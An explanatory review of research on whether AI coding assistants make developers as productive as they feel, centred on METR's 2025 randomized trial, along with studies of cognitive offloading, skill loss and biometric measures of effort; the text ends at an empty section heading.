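# Cognitive debt and skill loss from AI assistants, and the gap between felt and measured productivity

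## What the studies measure: speed, output, learning and skill

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft documents and write computer code on request. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to a mass public in November 2022, and programmers were among the keenest users. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a survey finding that, by 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted a coding assistant or wanted to.

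Researchers have asked whether AI assistants make people as productive as they feel, and what happens to people's own abilities when an assistant does part of the thinking. Economists and software engineers have mostly studied the first question, and psychologists and education researchers the second, but both can apply to the same person. Suppose a programmer who has fixed bugs with an assistant for a year says she works a fifth faster than before. We can ask whether she is right, and how well she would do if the assistant went offline tomorrow.

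### How fast it feels and how fast it is

Her "a fifth faster" is a case of perceived productivity, which is how much faster or more productive people say AI makes them, whether they forecast it beforehand or estimate it afterwards. Measured output is what the record of the work contains, such as minutes per task, changes merged into the product, defects or test scores. The perception gap is the difference between the two for the same people or the same kind of work. In the best-known case, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had lengthened it by 19%. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer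 types, in which participants underestimated their gains, so no fixed discount can correct what people report.

Across the literature the reports do run rosier than the records. Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results from studies of developer productivity by how the researchers had obtained them. Of the results that rested on perception, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative; of those that rested on objective measures, 54.5% were positive and 14.3% negative. These percentages pool different tools and tasks, and some papers contribute several results, so they don't tell us how far any one person overestimates. (The reviewers themselves call their statistical tests exploratory.)

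Some of the difference may come from the questionnaires. If developers are asked whether they agree that the tool improves their productivity, those who noticed no change and those who got slower will both disagree, so their answers can't be distinguished. Studies also measure "time saved" in different ways, such as seconds on a clock, a guessed percentage, or a point on an agreement scale.

Even with a better questionnaire, respondents would have to compare their work with something they never observed. Our programmer knows how long Tuesday's bug took with the assistant, but not how long it would have taken without it. Her employer's logs don't help much either, because she chose when to use the assistant. If she saved it for bugs with a clear description, those bugs might have gone quickly anyway. This is a selection effect, which occurs when the people or tasks included in a comparison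 differ from those left out.

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They found that the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 in the month they first used Anthropic's Claude Code, from a baseline of 0.9. But a developer may install Claude Code because they have already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language, in which case that decision explains both the tool and the new language. Even after many checks, Quispe and Xu describe their estimates as associations.

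A randomized trial deals with this by assigning AI to people or tasks at random. For example, a coin toss can decide whether a programmer may use the assistant on each bug. Hard and easy bugs will then be split roughly evenly between the two groups, so any difference in average time comes from the AI or from luck, and statisticians can put bounds on luck. But if a trial only randomizes access to the assistant and lets people use it as they please, those who ask for explanations and those who ask for finished answers have chosen their own groups. Any difference between them may come from the people rather than from how they used the assistant.

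### Two statistics, with an invented example

Suppose the programmer tosses her coin for each of 40 bugs and ends up fixing 20 with the assistant and 20 without. The bugs take her an average of 50 minutes with the assistant and 60 without it. The times vary a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of about 20 minutes.

The ten-minute saving could be due to luck alone. A 95% confidence interval, the usual choice, gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If she repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from roughly 3 minutes lost to 23 minutes saved. Because this range includes zero, she cannot rule out that the assistant has no effect on her speed, but she has not shown that it has none. With 160 bugs and the same averages, the interval would shrink to a saving of between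 4 and 16 minutes, and she could rule out zero.

Cohen's d measures how large the difference is compared with the ordinary variation. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread, here 10 / 20 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Because the units cancel, they can use d to roughly compare a difference in minutes in one study with a difference in quiz points in another. But d depends on the spread, so the same ten-minute difference gives a d of only 0.2 if the times for the bugs have a spread of 50 minutes.

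### Performance and learning

Everything so far concerns work done with the assistant available. Performance is how well someone does a task with whatever help they have, while learning is a lasting change in what they can do later without that help. Psychologists drew this distinction long before ChatGPT. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and retains little. They also criticize AI research for often blurring the distinction. A meta-analysis of 69 studies aimed to estimate the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on student learning, and reported a large gain in academic performance (0.7, on a scale close to Cohen's d). Much of that gain probably came from having the tool available.

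*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) expresses the distinction in symbols. Y is the immediate output, K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI, including on new kinds of problems and after some time has passed. Learning is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. For our programmer, Y is the number of bugs she closed this year, which her employer can track, but that number doesn't measure K₁. To measure K₁, someone would have to watch her work without the assistant, which employers don't ordinarily do.

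Performance with an AI assistant can differ sharply from performance without one. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an AI assistant finished a round of a board game with 27.3 of 64 discs, against 21.5 for players without one. In rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage, and the players who had done best with help tended to do somewhat worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). The AI group nonetheless rated their success in the unaided round higher than the comparison group rated theirs. The correlation doesn't prove that the help made players worse, since weaker players may have relied on it more.

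In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants also chose for themselves whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles, which weakens comparisons between those who asked and those who didn't. The 75 people who never asked provide a useful benchmark, since they went from 2.03 to 3.86 correct placements a minute through practice alone. Those who did ask performed better with AI than they did by themselves shortly afterwards.

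One possible reason that help might get in the way of learning is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* gives the examples of a diary entry and a phone reminder. In some experiments, external reminders cut memory errors tenfold or more. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people rely on a tool more when using it takes less time and effort, and go back to their own memory when it takes more. An assistant that can diagnose a bug from a pasted error message makes offloading very easy. But the effort it saves may be useful for learning, because practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties. Fan points out that a tool that removes the struggle by default would also remove the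 practice.

Overreliance, a separate problem, means accepting wrong AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. For example, the programmer might merge a fix that silences the error message but leaves the fault in place. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish this kind of mistake from a change in skill. The bias towards trusting an automated system disappears when the system is removed, but a weakened skill stays weak.

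Cognitive debt, a term popularized by a 2025 study of essay writing, is the idea that saving mental effort now weakens people's memory, understanding or skill later. It is a hypothesis about ΔK, and the word "debt" assumes that the loss will eventually matter. It may never matter for a skill that nobody will need again without the tool.

### Three ways to be worse without the tool

Suppose the assistant goes down and the programmer has a terrible day. At least three things could have happened to her over the year.

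She may never have had the skill. Perhaps her company moved part of its product to Rust, a language she didn't know, and the assistant wrote her Rust fixes from the start. Medical educators call this never-skilling, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define in *AI as Teammate* as the failure to acquire a competency that should have formed. Quispe and Xu note that developers in their study who ship code in a new language with an agent have widened what they can produce, but that this doesn't mean they could write the code unassisted. A before-and-after test of the programmer's Rust would show no decline and might show a small gain. The loss would show up only in a comparison with somebody who learned Rust without the assistant and got further.

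People who perform badly just after losing AI help may still have the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI raised performance while people had it. Once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without AI, possibly because they had come to expect immediate answers. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse 20 minutes after a single writing session than people who had never used the tool, while those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not. Lower effort, a changed approach or missed practice on the topic are all likelier explanations than a loss of reasoning ability in one session.

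The third possibility is skill loss, or deskilling: a lasting decline in something she used to do well. It is the most alarming of the three and the hardest to establish, because it requires tests before and after, with enough time or practice in between for temporary rustiness to wear off. Outside AI, *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested trainees a year after they learned to suture under a microscope. They were slow on their first attempt. One more attempt restored their original speed and improved their stitching, though not to its earlier quality, so a single test would have made the whole decline look like lasting loss.

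*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before an AI detection system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months of data also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or were just less alert when working without AI.

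Studies less often test a fourth possibility, that a person carries an error from the AI's output into their own later reasoning. Greengrass (2026) calls this mis-skilling in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*.

Macnamara and colleagues suspect that the programmer would not notice her skills declining. Someone who gives up a task altogether knows they are out of practice, but she still fixes bugs successfully every day and has stopped doing only part of the thinking. The argument was theoretical when they made it in 2024, and they knew of no research then on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. If it is right, the two opening questions are connected, because the output that makes her feel productive would also hide the decline.

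### From code completion to agents

The tools have changed a great deal. Quispe and Xu divide them by who carries out the work. A first-generation tool proposes text, and the developer must read it, insert it and run it. GitHub Copilot, generally released in June 2022, and ChatGPT are examples. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Vibe Coding* that, from 2023, editors such as Cursor let the AI read and change a whole project while the developer reviewed each step. The second generation consists of coding agents, AI systems that read files, edit code, run commands and tests, and try again when something fails, with little human input. Claude Code, which Anthropic generally released in May 2025, is one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports that a model must resolve in real projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to above 70% by May 2025.

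METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the progress of AI agents with a measure it calls the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of a well-specified task at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time, measured in the hours a human expert new to the project would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),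 the newest models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

AI models still do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Most of the research is about older tools. Quispe and Xu found in July 2026 that every productivity study they reviewed had tested completion or chat. The learning trials that Fan collects also test chat tools, with school pupils using a GPT-4 tutor or students writing essays with ChatGPT. The studies are also short. Of the 45 that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, 34 observed people on a single occasion. Our programmer's year with an assistant is longer than almost any of the studies, and by late 2026 she would probably be spending it with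 an agent. With a completion tool she read the code before accepting it, but with an agent she can describe the bug, wait, and check that the tests pass. She gets less practice that way, though deciding what to ask for and judging the result may train other abilities.

Trials with current models have begun to appear. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to make the progress that the other group made in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI, so the pilot measured the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain over working without AI.

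## The 2025 trial in which developers felt faster and were slower

METR ran the trial, in which developers believed AI had cut their working time by a fifth when it had lengthened it by about that much. METR wanted to know how much AI tools were speeding up skilled programmers on real work, and the existing evidence left room for doubt. As Becker and colleagues point out, some earlier experiments had timed people on set exercises, including one in which developers with AI finished a basic web server 56% faster. But a small, self-contained program like that is unlike most of what professionals do all day, and it probably resembles a lot of the code the models were trained on. Other studies had counted what people produced in their ordinary jobs, such as lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, because it writes wordier code and makes it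 easy to split one job into several changes.

### Tasks first, then the coin

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public and which outsiders can offer to improve. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers were experts on the code they would be changing, having worked on their own project for an average of five years and made about 1,500 changes to it.

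Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the big ones so that most would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and barred on 110.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, the paid version of the Cursor editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. When AI was disallowed, they could not use any generative AI, including language-model autocomplete. In both cases they worked much as usual, writing the change, typically having another developer review it, and fixing whatever the reviewer objected to. They logged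 their active working time before and after the review, so the recorded time included those fixes. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, the result couldn't influence which tasks they chose. If a developer tossed the coin first, she could pick something AI does well when the coin allowed AI, and a fix she could do from memory when it didn't. The two groups would then contain different kinds of work, which would reintroduce the selection effect. Fixing the list in advance also fixes the unit of measurement, so one bug counts as one bug whether the repair takes ten lines or two hundred. The developers also made their forecasts before the toss, so its outcome couldn't affect those forecasts, which makes them a fair measure of how hard each task was.

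Developers could still decide how thoroughly to do each job. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast the work would take without it. That difference could easily be luck (a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 16% of the time), but they might also have done bigger versions of the same jobs, in which case part of the slowdown would be extra work rather than lost time. However, the developers who reported that AI led them to do more were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

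### From 34% to 19%

The quantity that Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate is the proportional change in working time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

E stands for the expected value, roughly the long-run average. S is −50% if AI halves the time, 0 if it makes no difference, and 100% if it doubles the time. Putting the trial's plain averages into this formula gives 34%, so tasks took about a third longer on average when developers could use AI.

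That figure is too high, because the coin happened to give the AI group slightly harder work. The developers' own forecasts for working without AI averaged 116 minutes for the tasks that ended up in the AI group and 106 minutes for the rest. There was nothing wrong with the coin. A gap of that size comes up by luck more than a quarter of the time. But it makes AI look worse than it was, so Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, which compares tasks of similar forecast difficulty:

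log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The coefficients α and δ describe how forecasts relate to actual times. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between tasks with AI and tasks without it that had the same forecast, so e^β − 1 gives the effect as a percentage. In the trial β is about 0.174, which makes S 19%.

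Adjusting for the harder tasks accounts for most of the drop from 34%. The ratio of the forecasts, 116 to 106, is about 1.09, and dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by that leaves a slowdown of 22% or 23%. The rest probably comes from using logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight than a plain average does.

METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in task time, so the data are compatible with AI having made almost no difference or having made tasks take over a third longer.

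### A task of 100 minutes

Take a task that would need 100 minutes without AI, and apply each group's average expectation to it.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (39% less time) | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast (38% less) | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work (24% less) | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the work (20% less) | 80 |
| Measured in the trial (19% more) | 119, with an interval of 102 to 139 |

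The gap between the 80 minutes developers believed they took and the 119 METR measured is 39 minutes. Even at the favourable end of the interval, 102 minutes, their belief would be 22 minutes too low. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that these developers overestimated their speedup than that AI slowed them down. METR (2025) considered leading with the overestimate for this reason, and because it seemed likelier to hold in other settings, but put the slowdown in the headline. The slowdown was a real, measured effect, and METR had published work showing that AI agents were improving quickly, so playing down a result that fit poorly with that work could have misled readers.

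Outside experts predicted the result less accurately than the developers did. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. The experts knew how the experiment worked, which projects it used and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The economists' predictions ranged from 80% less time to 82% more, but three quarters of them expected AI to cut the time by at least a quarter.

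The developers were asked about AI's effect on their speed in different ways before and after the trial. Beforehand they estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. Afterwards they answered a single question about the whole study, entering 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow. Some answered up to six weeks after their last task, which may have blurred their memories. But the average speedups they predicted and later reported (24% and 20%) are so close that the change of question can't have mattered much.

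The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast savings shrank. But they overestimated how much time AI would save overall, and working with the tools during the study barely changed that. General research on self-reports helps explain why.

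### Where the time went

Developers usually recorded their screens while they worked. METR had people watch 128 of the recordings (143 hours) and note what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues discarded recordings with technical faults, cheating or a large mismatch with the developer's logged time, which left 74 recordings (84 hours) to analyse.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading, and looking things up. They now also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI to respond, and reviewing its output. They were idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time (11 minutes of a 119-minute task), and waiting took about 4% (5 minutes).

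Both figures look small, and a developer could easily overlook them, but AI saves time overall only if the time saved on typing and searching exceeds the time spent on all the new activities. The waiting figure may also understate the time lost to waiting, since some of it could be counted as idleness or distraction, as when one developer used Twitter while waiting. The shares may not hold for longer tasks, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings.

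### Twenty candidate causes

The slowdown surprised METR, so the team looked for features of the setting that might have caused it. The first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues examines 20 possible factors. The evidence supported five, was unclear or mixed for nine and went against six. A later revision added a 21st, that heavy AI users may have been reluctant to join a study that would bar them from using AI half the time, and rated the evidence for it unclear.

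Over-optimism, one of the five supported factors, is needed to explain the result. Developers didn't have to use AI, so any who could tell that it was slowing them down would have stopped, and S could hardly have risen much above zero. They kept using it because they thought it was saving them time. Other factors must also have contributed, since over-optimism doesn't explain why AI slowed them down.

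The developers knew their projects extremely well. For each task in the second half of the trial, they rated how experienced they were with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on the tasks where they were most expert and on those they could do from memory. It could help a great deal with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) estimated that he would have needed three more hours without AI.

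The size of the projects mattered too. Developers described the AI making stray changes in other parts of the code, which they had to find and undo. The evidence for this explanation is mostly their testimony, plus earlier trials that found big speedups on small, new programs.

AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw away all of its code and wrote the solution himself.

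The last of the five factors is unwritten knowledge. After five years on a project, a developer knows that an odd-looking line has to stay because some old system depends on it. The AI doesn't know this, and it is hard to put all such knowledge into a prompt. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor. This factor probably overlaps a good deal with familiarity and size, since old, large projects accumulate the most unwritten knowledge and long-serving developers hold most of it.

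The evidence is unclear on nine possible explanations for the slowdown, some of which could matter a lot. Developers may have been trading speed for ease. Some found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended, which a mistaken belief about speed probably doesn't fully explain. A developer could reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes 19% longer. Developers may also have used AI more than they normally would because they knew they were in a study about AI. The other possible explanations are the shorter-than-usual tasks, the temptation to do more than the task required, the order in which developers did their tasks, poor first drafts, weak skill with the tools, waiting time, and the modest amount of computing that Cursor used for each request.

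The six unlikely explanations for the slowdown are mostly possible flaws in the experiment. One is an unfamiliar editor, but developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Cheating was rare, with AI used in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was banned. Unfinished tasks, outdated models, the way time was measured and the choice of statistical method did not explain the slowdown either.

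Becker and colleagues rightly call this analysis speculative. A trial of 246 tasks is barely large enough to detect an overall effect of 19%, and splitting the tasks by expertise or editor leaves groups small enough for chance to produce a pattern.

### How well the result holds up

The trial had only 16 developers, and they contributed unequally, with one supplying 28 tasks and another 2. The published confidence interval describes the uncertainty if the same developers did more tasks. When Becker and colleagues also simulated drawing a new set of developers, the interval became somewhat wider. The published interval's lower end was a 2% slowdown, so a little widening would be enough to reach zero. AI probably slowed down these particular developers, but a different 16 might have shown an effect closer to zero.

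Individual results are even less certain. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and four were faster. One of the four, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%. He told The Decoder (2025) that the others did not lack skill, but that developers treat language models as a "magic bullet" and spend too long on them because the models often seem close to a solution. That fits the developer who lost an hour to a dead end. It is much harder to tell whether Anthony's approach made him faster. The average developer did only about 15 tasks, so the uncertainty around one person's result is about four times as large as the uncertainty around the group's. By a rough calculation, even if AI had truly slowed all 16 by the same 19%, chance would have made four or five of them look faster, which is consistent with the four who did.

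Many critics focused on the developers' experience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before the trial. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suspected that learning to use AI coding tools well takes far longer than most people expect, and that the developers were still learning during the trial. Consistent with this, the only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI.

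That evidence weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including him in the experienced group cuts its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Among developers with less than 50 hours of Cursor experience, Becker and colleagues found no sign that the slowdown shrank with practice, and excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made no real difference.

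Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison online. He argued that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently, because developers in some earlier trials had no more experience with their tools and still got faster. More than 90% of the developers had used language models before, and most knew the editor on which Cursor is based. The expert forecasters expected large time savings even though METR had told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor, a figure that was too low. Rush granted that some skills might come only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial couldn't measure those.

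Rush also made a point that connects this trial to the research on skill loss. If METR had recruited people who had used AI every day for years, their unaided skills might have faded. They would then work more slowly without AI, and the measured benefit of AI would be larger even though the AI was no better. Because such a trial measures the difference between aided and unaided work, researchers can't use it to distinguish a good tool from a weakened user unless they also know how fast the user used to be.

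Recht (2025) objected that developers could do their tasks in any order, and the time spent on one task can depend on the tasks before it. People get quicker with a new tool as they practice, for example, and slower as they tire. Statisticians call these interference effects, and they can bias an estimate even when tasks are assigned at random. If learning the tool had been a big factor, leaving out the early AI tasks should have shrunk the slowdown, and it didn't. Tiredness would make the times noisier, but it would bias the comparison only if developers did AI tasks at different times of day from the others, for example by saving them for when they were worn out. None reported doing this, but METR didn't see their whole working week and left this among the possible explanations it considered unclear.

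The study uses the times developers reported, though it treats their estimates of AI's effect as unreliable. Logging the minutes spent on a task is much easier than judging how long it would have taken some other way. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' logs. METR also had to estimate the post-review time for 27 tasks that no one had reviewed by the end of the study. Under the extreme assumption that these tasks needed an extra hour each in one group and no extra time in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group needed the hour.

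The hourly pay is another possible weakness, since it gave developers no reason to hurry. METR chose it because a bonus for each finished task would have rewarded them for splitting up tasks or lowering their standards. The pay was the same with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if it made developers hurry less when they had AI. This is possible, given the extra idle time in the recordings, but there is no direct evidence for it.

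Three developers left 7 of their no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left 6 of their AI tasks unfinished. Among the developers who finished everything, tasks still took 21% longer with AI. Developers also deliberately gave up on 24 other tasks, most often because the tasks turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the rules on AI were not the reason.

### What the trial does not show

METR expected people to overgeneralize, and Becker and colleagues list the conclusions that the trial does not support. It doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since few of them work on million-line projects that they have known for five years. The result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects, or for people working in code they don't know. It provides no evidence about work outside software, or about developers with far more AI experience. It also doesn't show that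 AI slowed these 16 developers down on every task, or that better prompts or more computing power couldn't have made the same models more useful.

The trial also doesn't show that later models would fail in the same setting. While it was running, METR had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often get the core of a task right on several of the same projects. It left out the projects' other requirements, such as documentation, tests and the house style for code. A developer who has to add these may not save much time, but a better agent could add them. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025, and its raw results leaned towards a speedup, though by then many developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

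## How self-reports differ from measurements, and why

The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The trial had only sixteen developers, so it can't show how common that mistake is, but the wider literature leans the same way. In the review by Wittig and colleagues, perceptions were positive more often than objective measures, mostly because they were neutral less often (17% of the time, compared with 30% for objective measures). Negative results were uncommon for both. The usual mismatch is therefore a reported gain where measurements show little change. The 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly, is an extreme case.

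Some of the difference may come from how the reviewers had to score the results. If a study had run a statistical test, they counted a gain only when it was statistically significant, so they scored a real but small gain in a small study as neutral. If a study only described a tendency, they accepted its authors' interpretation. They scored 81% of the described tendencies as positive but only 54% of the tested effects. Researchers probably test objective data more often than opinions. If so, objective results faced the stricter standard more often.

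Five of the eight results on how developers rated the AI tools themselves were negative, mostly complaints about wrong answers. Many people apparently think the tools are unreliable but still make them more productive.

Few studies compare felt and measured productivity for the same people. METR knows of only one field experiment that did so on the same scale, its own 2025 trial. Laboratory results are mixed. The programmers in the web-server experiment with GitHub Copilot underestimated their gain. In another Copilot experiment, by Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022), the tool improved neither speed nor success, yet 79% of participants preferred to have it. Comparing separate surveys and experiments is also difficult, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Overestimation seems common, but nobody has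 a reliable figure for its typical size.

### A survey beside editor logs

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with JetBrains, which makes code editors, to compare opinions with behaviour on a larger scale. They surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI. Of these, 82.3% said AI had raised their productivity, two people said it had lowered it, and 56.5% said they now spent less time coding.

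The researchers also analysed two years of editor logs, from October 2022 to October 2024, for 800 developers. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant at least once a month from April 2024 onwards, and half had never used it. The researchers counted certain actions by each developer every month and estimated how fast the counts were changing.

| Survey question | Survey answers | Action counted in the logs | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users |
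|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% said it rose | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48.4% said it rose | Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing one's own code | 43.5% more, 50% no change | Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from elsewhere | 37.1% more, 43.5% no change | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching between tasks | 25.8% more, 53.2% no change | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

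The logs show that the AI users became more active in the editor, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean more productivity. Typing has the same weakness as lines of code, since some of it is soon deleted. For every 100-character increase in typing, deletions increased by about 17 among AI users and about 10 among non-users. A developer whose assistant writes most of the code could also type less and finish more. The researchers didn't count hours, so they couldn't check the claim about coding time.

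The comparison is also loose because the survey respondents were not the developers in the logs, and more of them used ChatGPT or Copilot than the JetBrains assistant. Some of the logged "non-users" may have used those tools too. The AI users were busier in general, and Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that energetic developers may have been more likely to adopt AI. The logs begin 18 months before the period that defined an AI user, so the assistant can't explain all of the growth.

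People might miss changes in their own habits because the changes build up slowly. In the logs, the monthly number of returns to the editor rose by 6.4 each month, which comes to about 150 more a month after two years, or seven more per working day. About half the respondents reported no change in how often they switched.

### When work feels lighter

One explanation for the perception gap is that people mistake less effort for less time. If the assistant writes the tedious parts, the work is easier and may seem shorter. Almost all the evidence is about whether work with AI takes less mental effort, and little of it is about whether easier work seems shorter.

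*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study recruited 60 computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen, about four fifths of whom used AI every day. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two Java tasks, one with ChatGPT (the 4o-mini model) beside the editor and one without AI. One task was to write the logic a phone uses to choose its network connection, and the other was to write a simple online shop. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and which one came with AI. They gave the instructions mostly as diagrams so that students couldn't just paste them into ChatGPT.

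An EEG headset recorded each student's electrical brain activity, and an eye tracker recorded blinks and how long the eyes rested on each spot. In Bari, a wristband also recorded heart rhythm and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Copenhagen had no wristbands, so the heart and skin data come from 34 students. After each task, the students rated their workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The researchers had planned to run automatic tests on the code, but no student's program compiled and ran against them, so they graded correctness by hand.

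Only two of the ten bodily measures differed between work with AI and work without it. The ratio of theta to alpha brain waves, which tends to rise with mental effort, was lower with AI. When the researchers analysed the two tasks separately, this difference appeared only in the first. In the second task, students blinked more with AI. People tend to blink less when they concentrate on a screen, so this also fits with less mental effort.

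Both effects were small. AI and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the brain-wave ratio, and differences between students explained far more. The researchers corrected for multiple tests within each type of signal but not across all ten measures, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely. Undergraduates and graduate students reacted alike, but they differ much less in experience than junior and veteran employees do.

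Bodily signs of effort were also a poorer guide to results when students used AI. Early and midway through the task, students' skin conductance was related to how well they did, but only when they worked without AI. Halfway through, students who blinked more tended to do better without AI and worse with it. Blinking may have reflected ease without AI and inattention with it, but the experiment can't determine whether it did.

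Burelli and colleagues conclude that developers can still assess their performance accurately when they use AI, which is a better result than the 2025 trial might suggest, but their figures support this only weakly. Students who rated their performance highly had about 3.1 times the odds of a high score without AI, and this odds ratio works out at about 1.4 with AI. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), so the data fit both an intact sense of one's performance and a badly weakened one. The link between reported effort and scores was steadier, and students who reported working hard tended to score lower in both conditions.

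The second step, that an easier task feels shorter, is a plausible guess that this experiment can't test. Every student used the full 20 minutes, so there was no difference in time for them to misjudge, and nobody asked them how long the work felt.

### Work that people don't count

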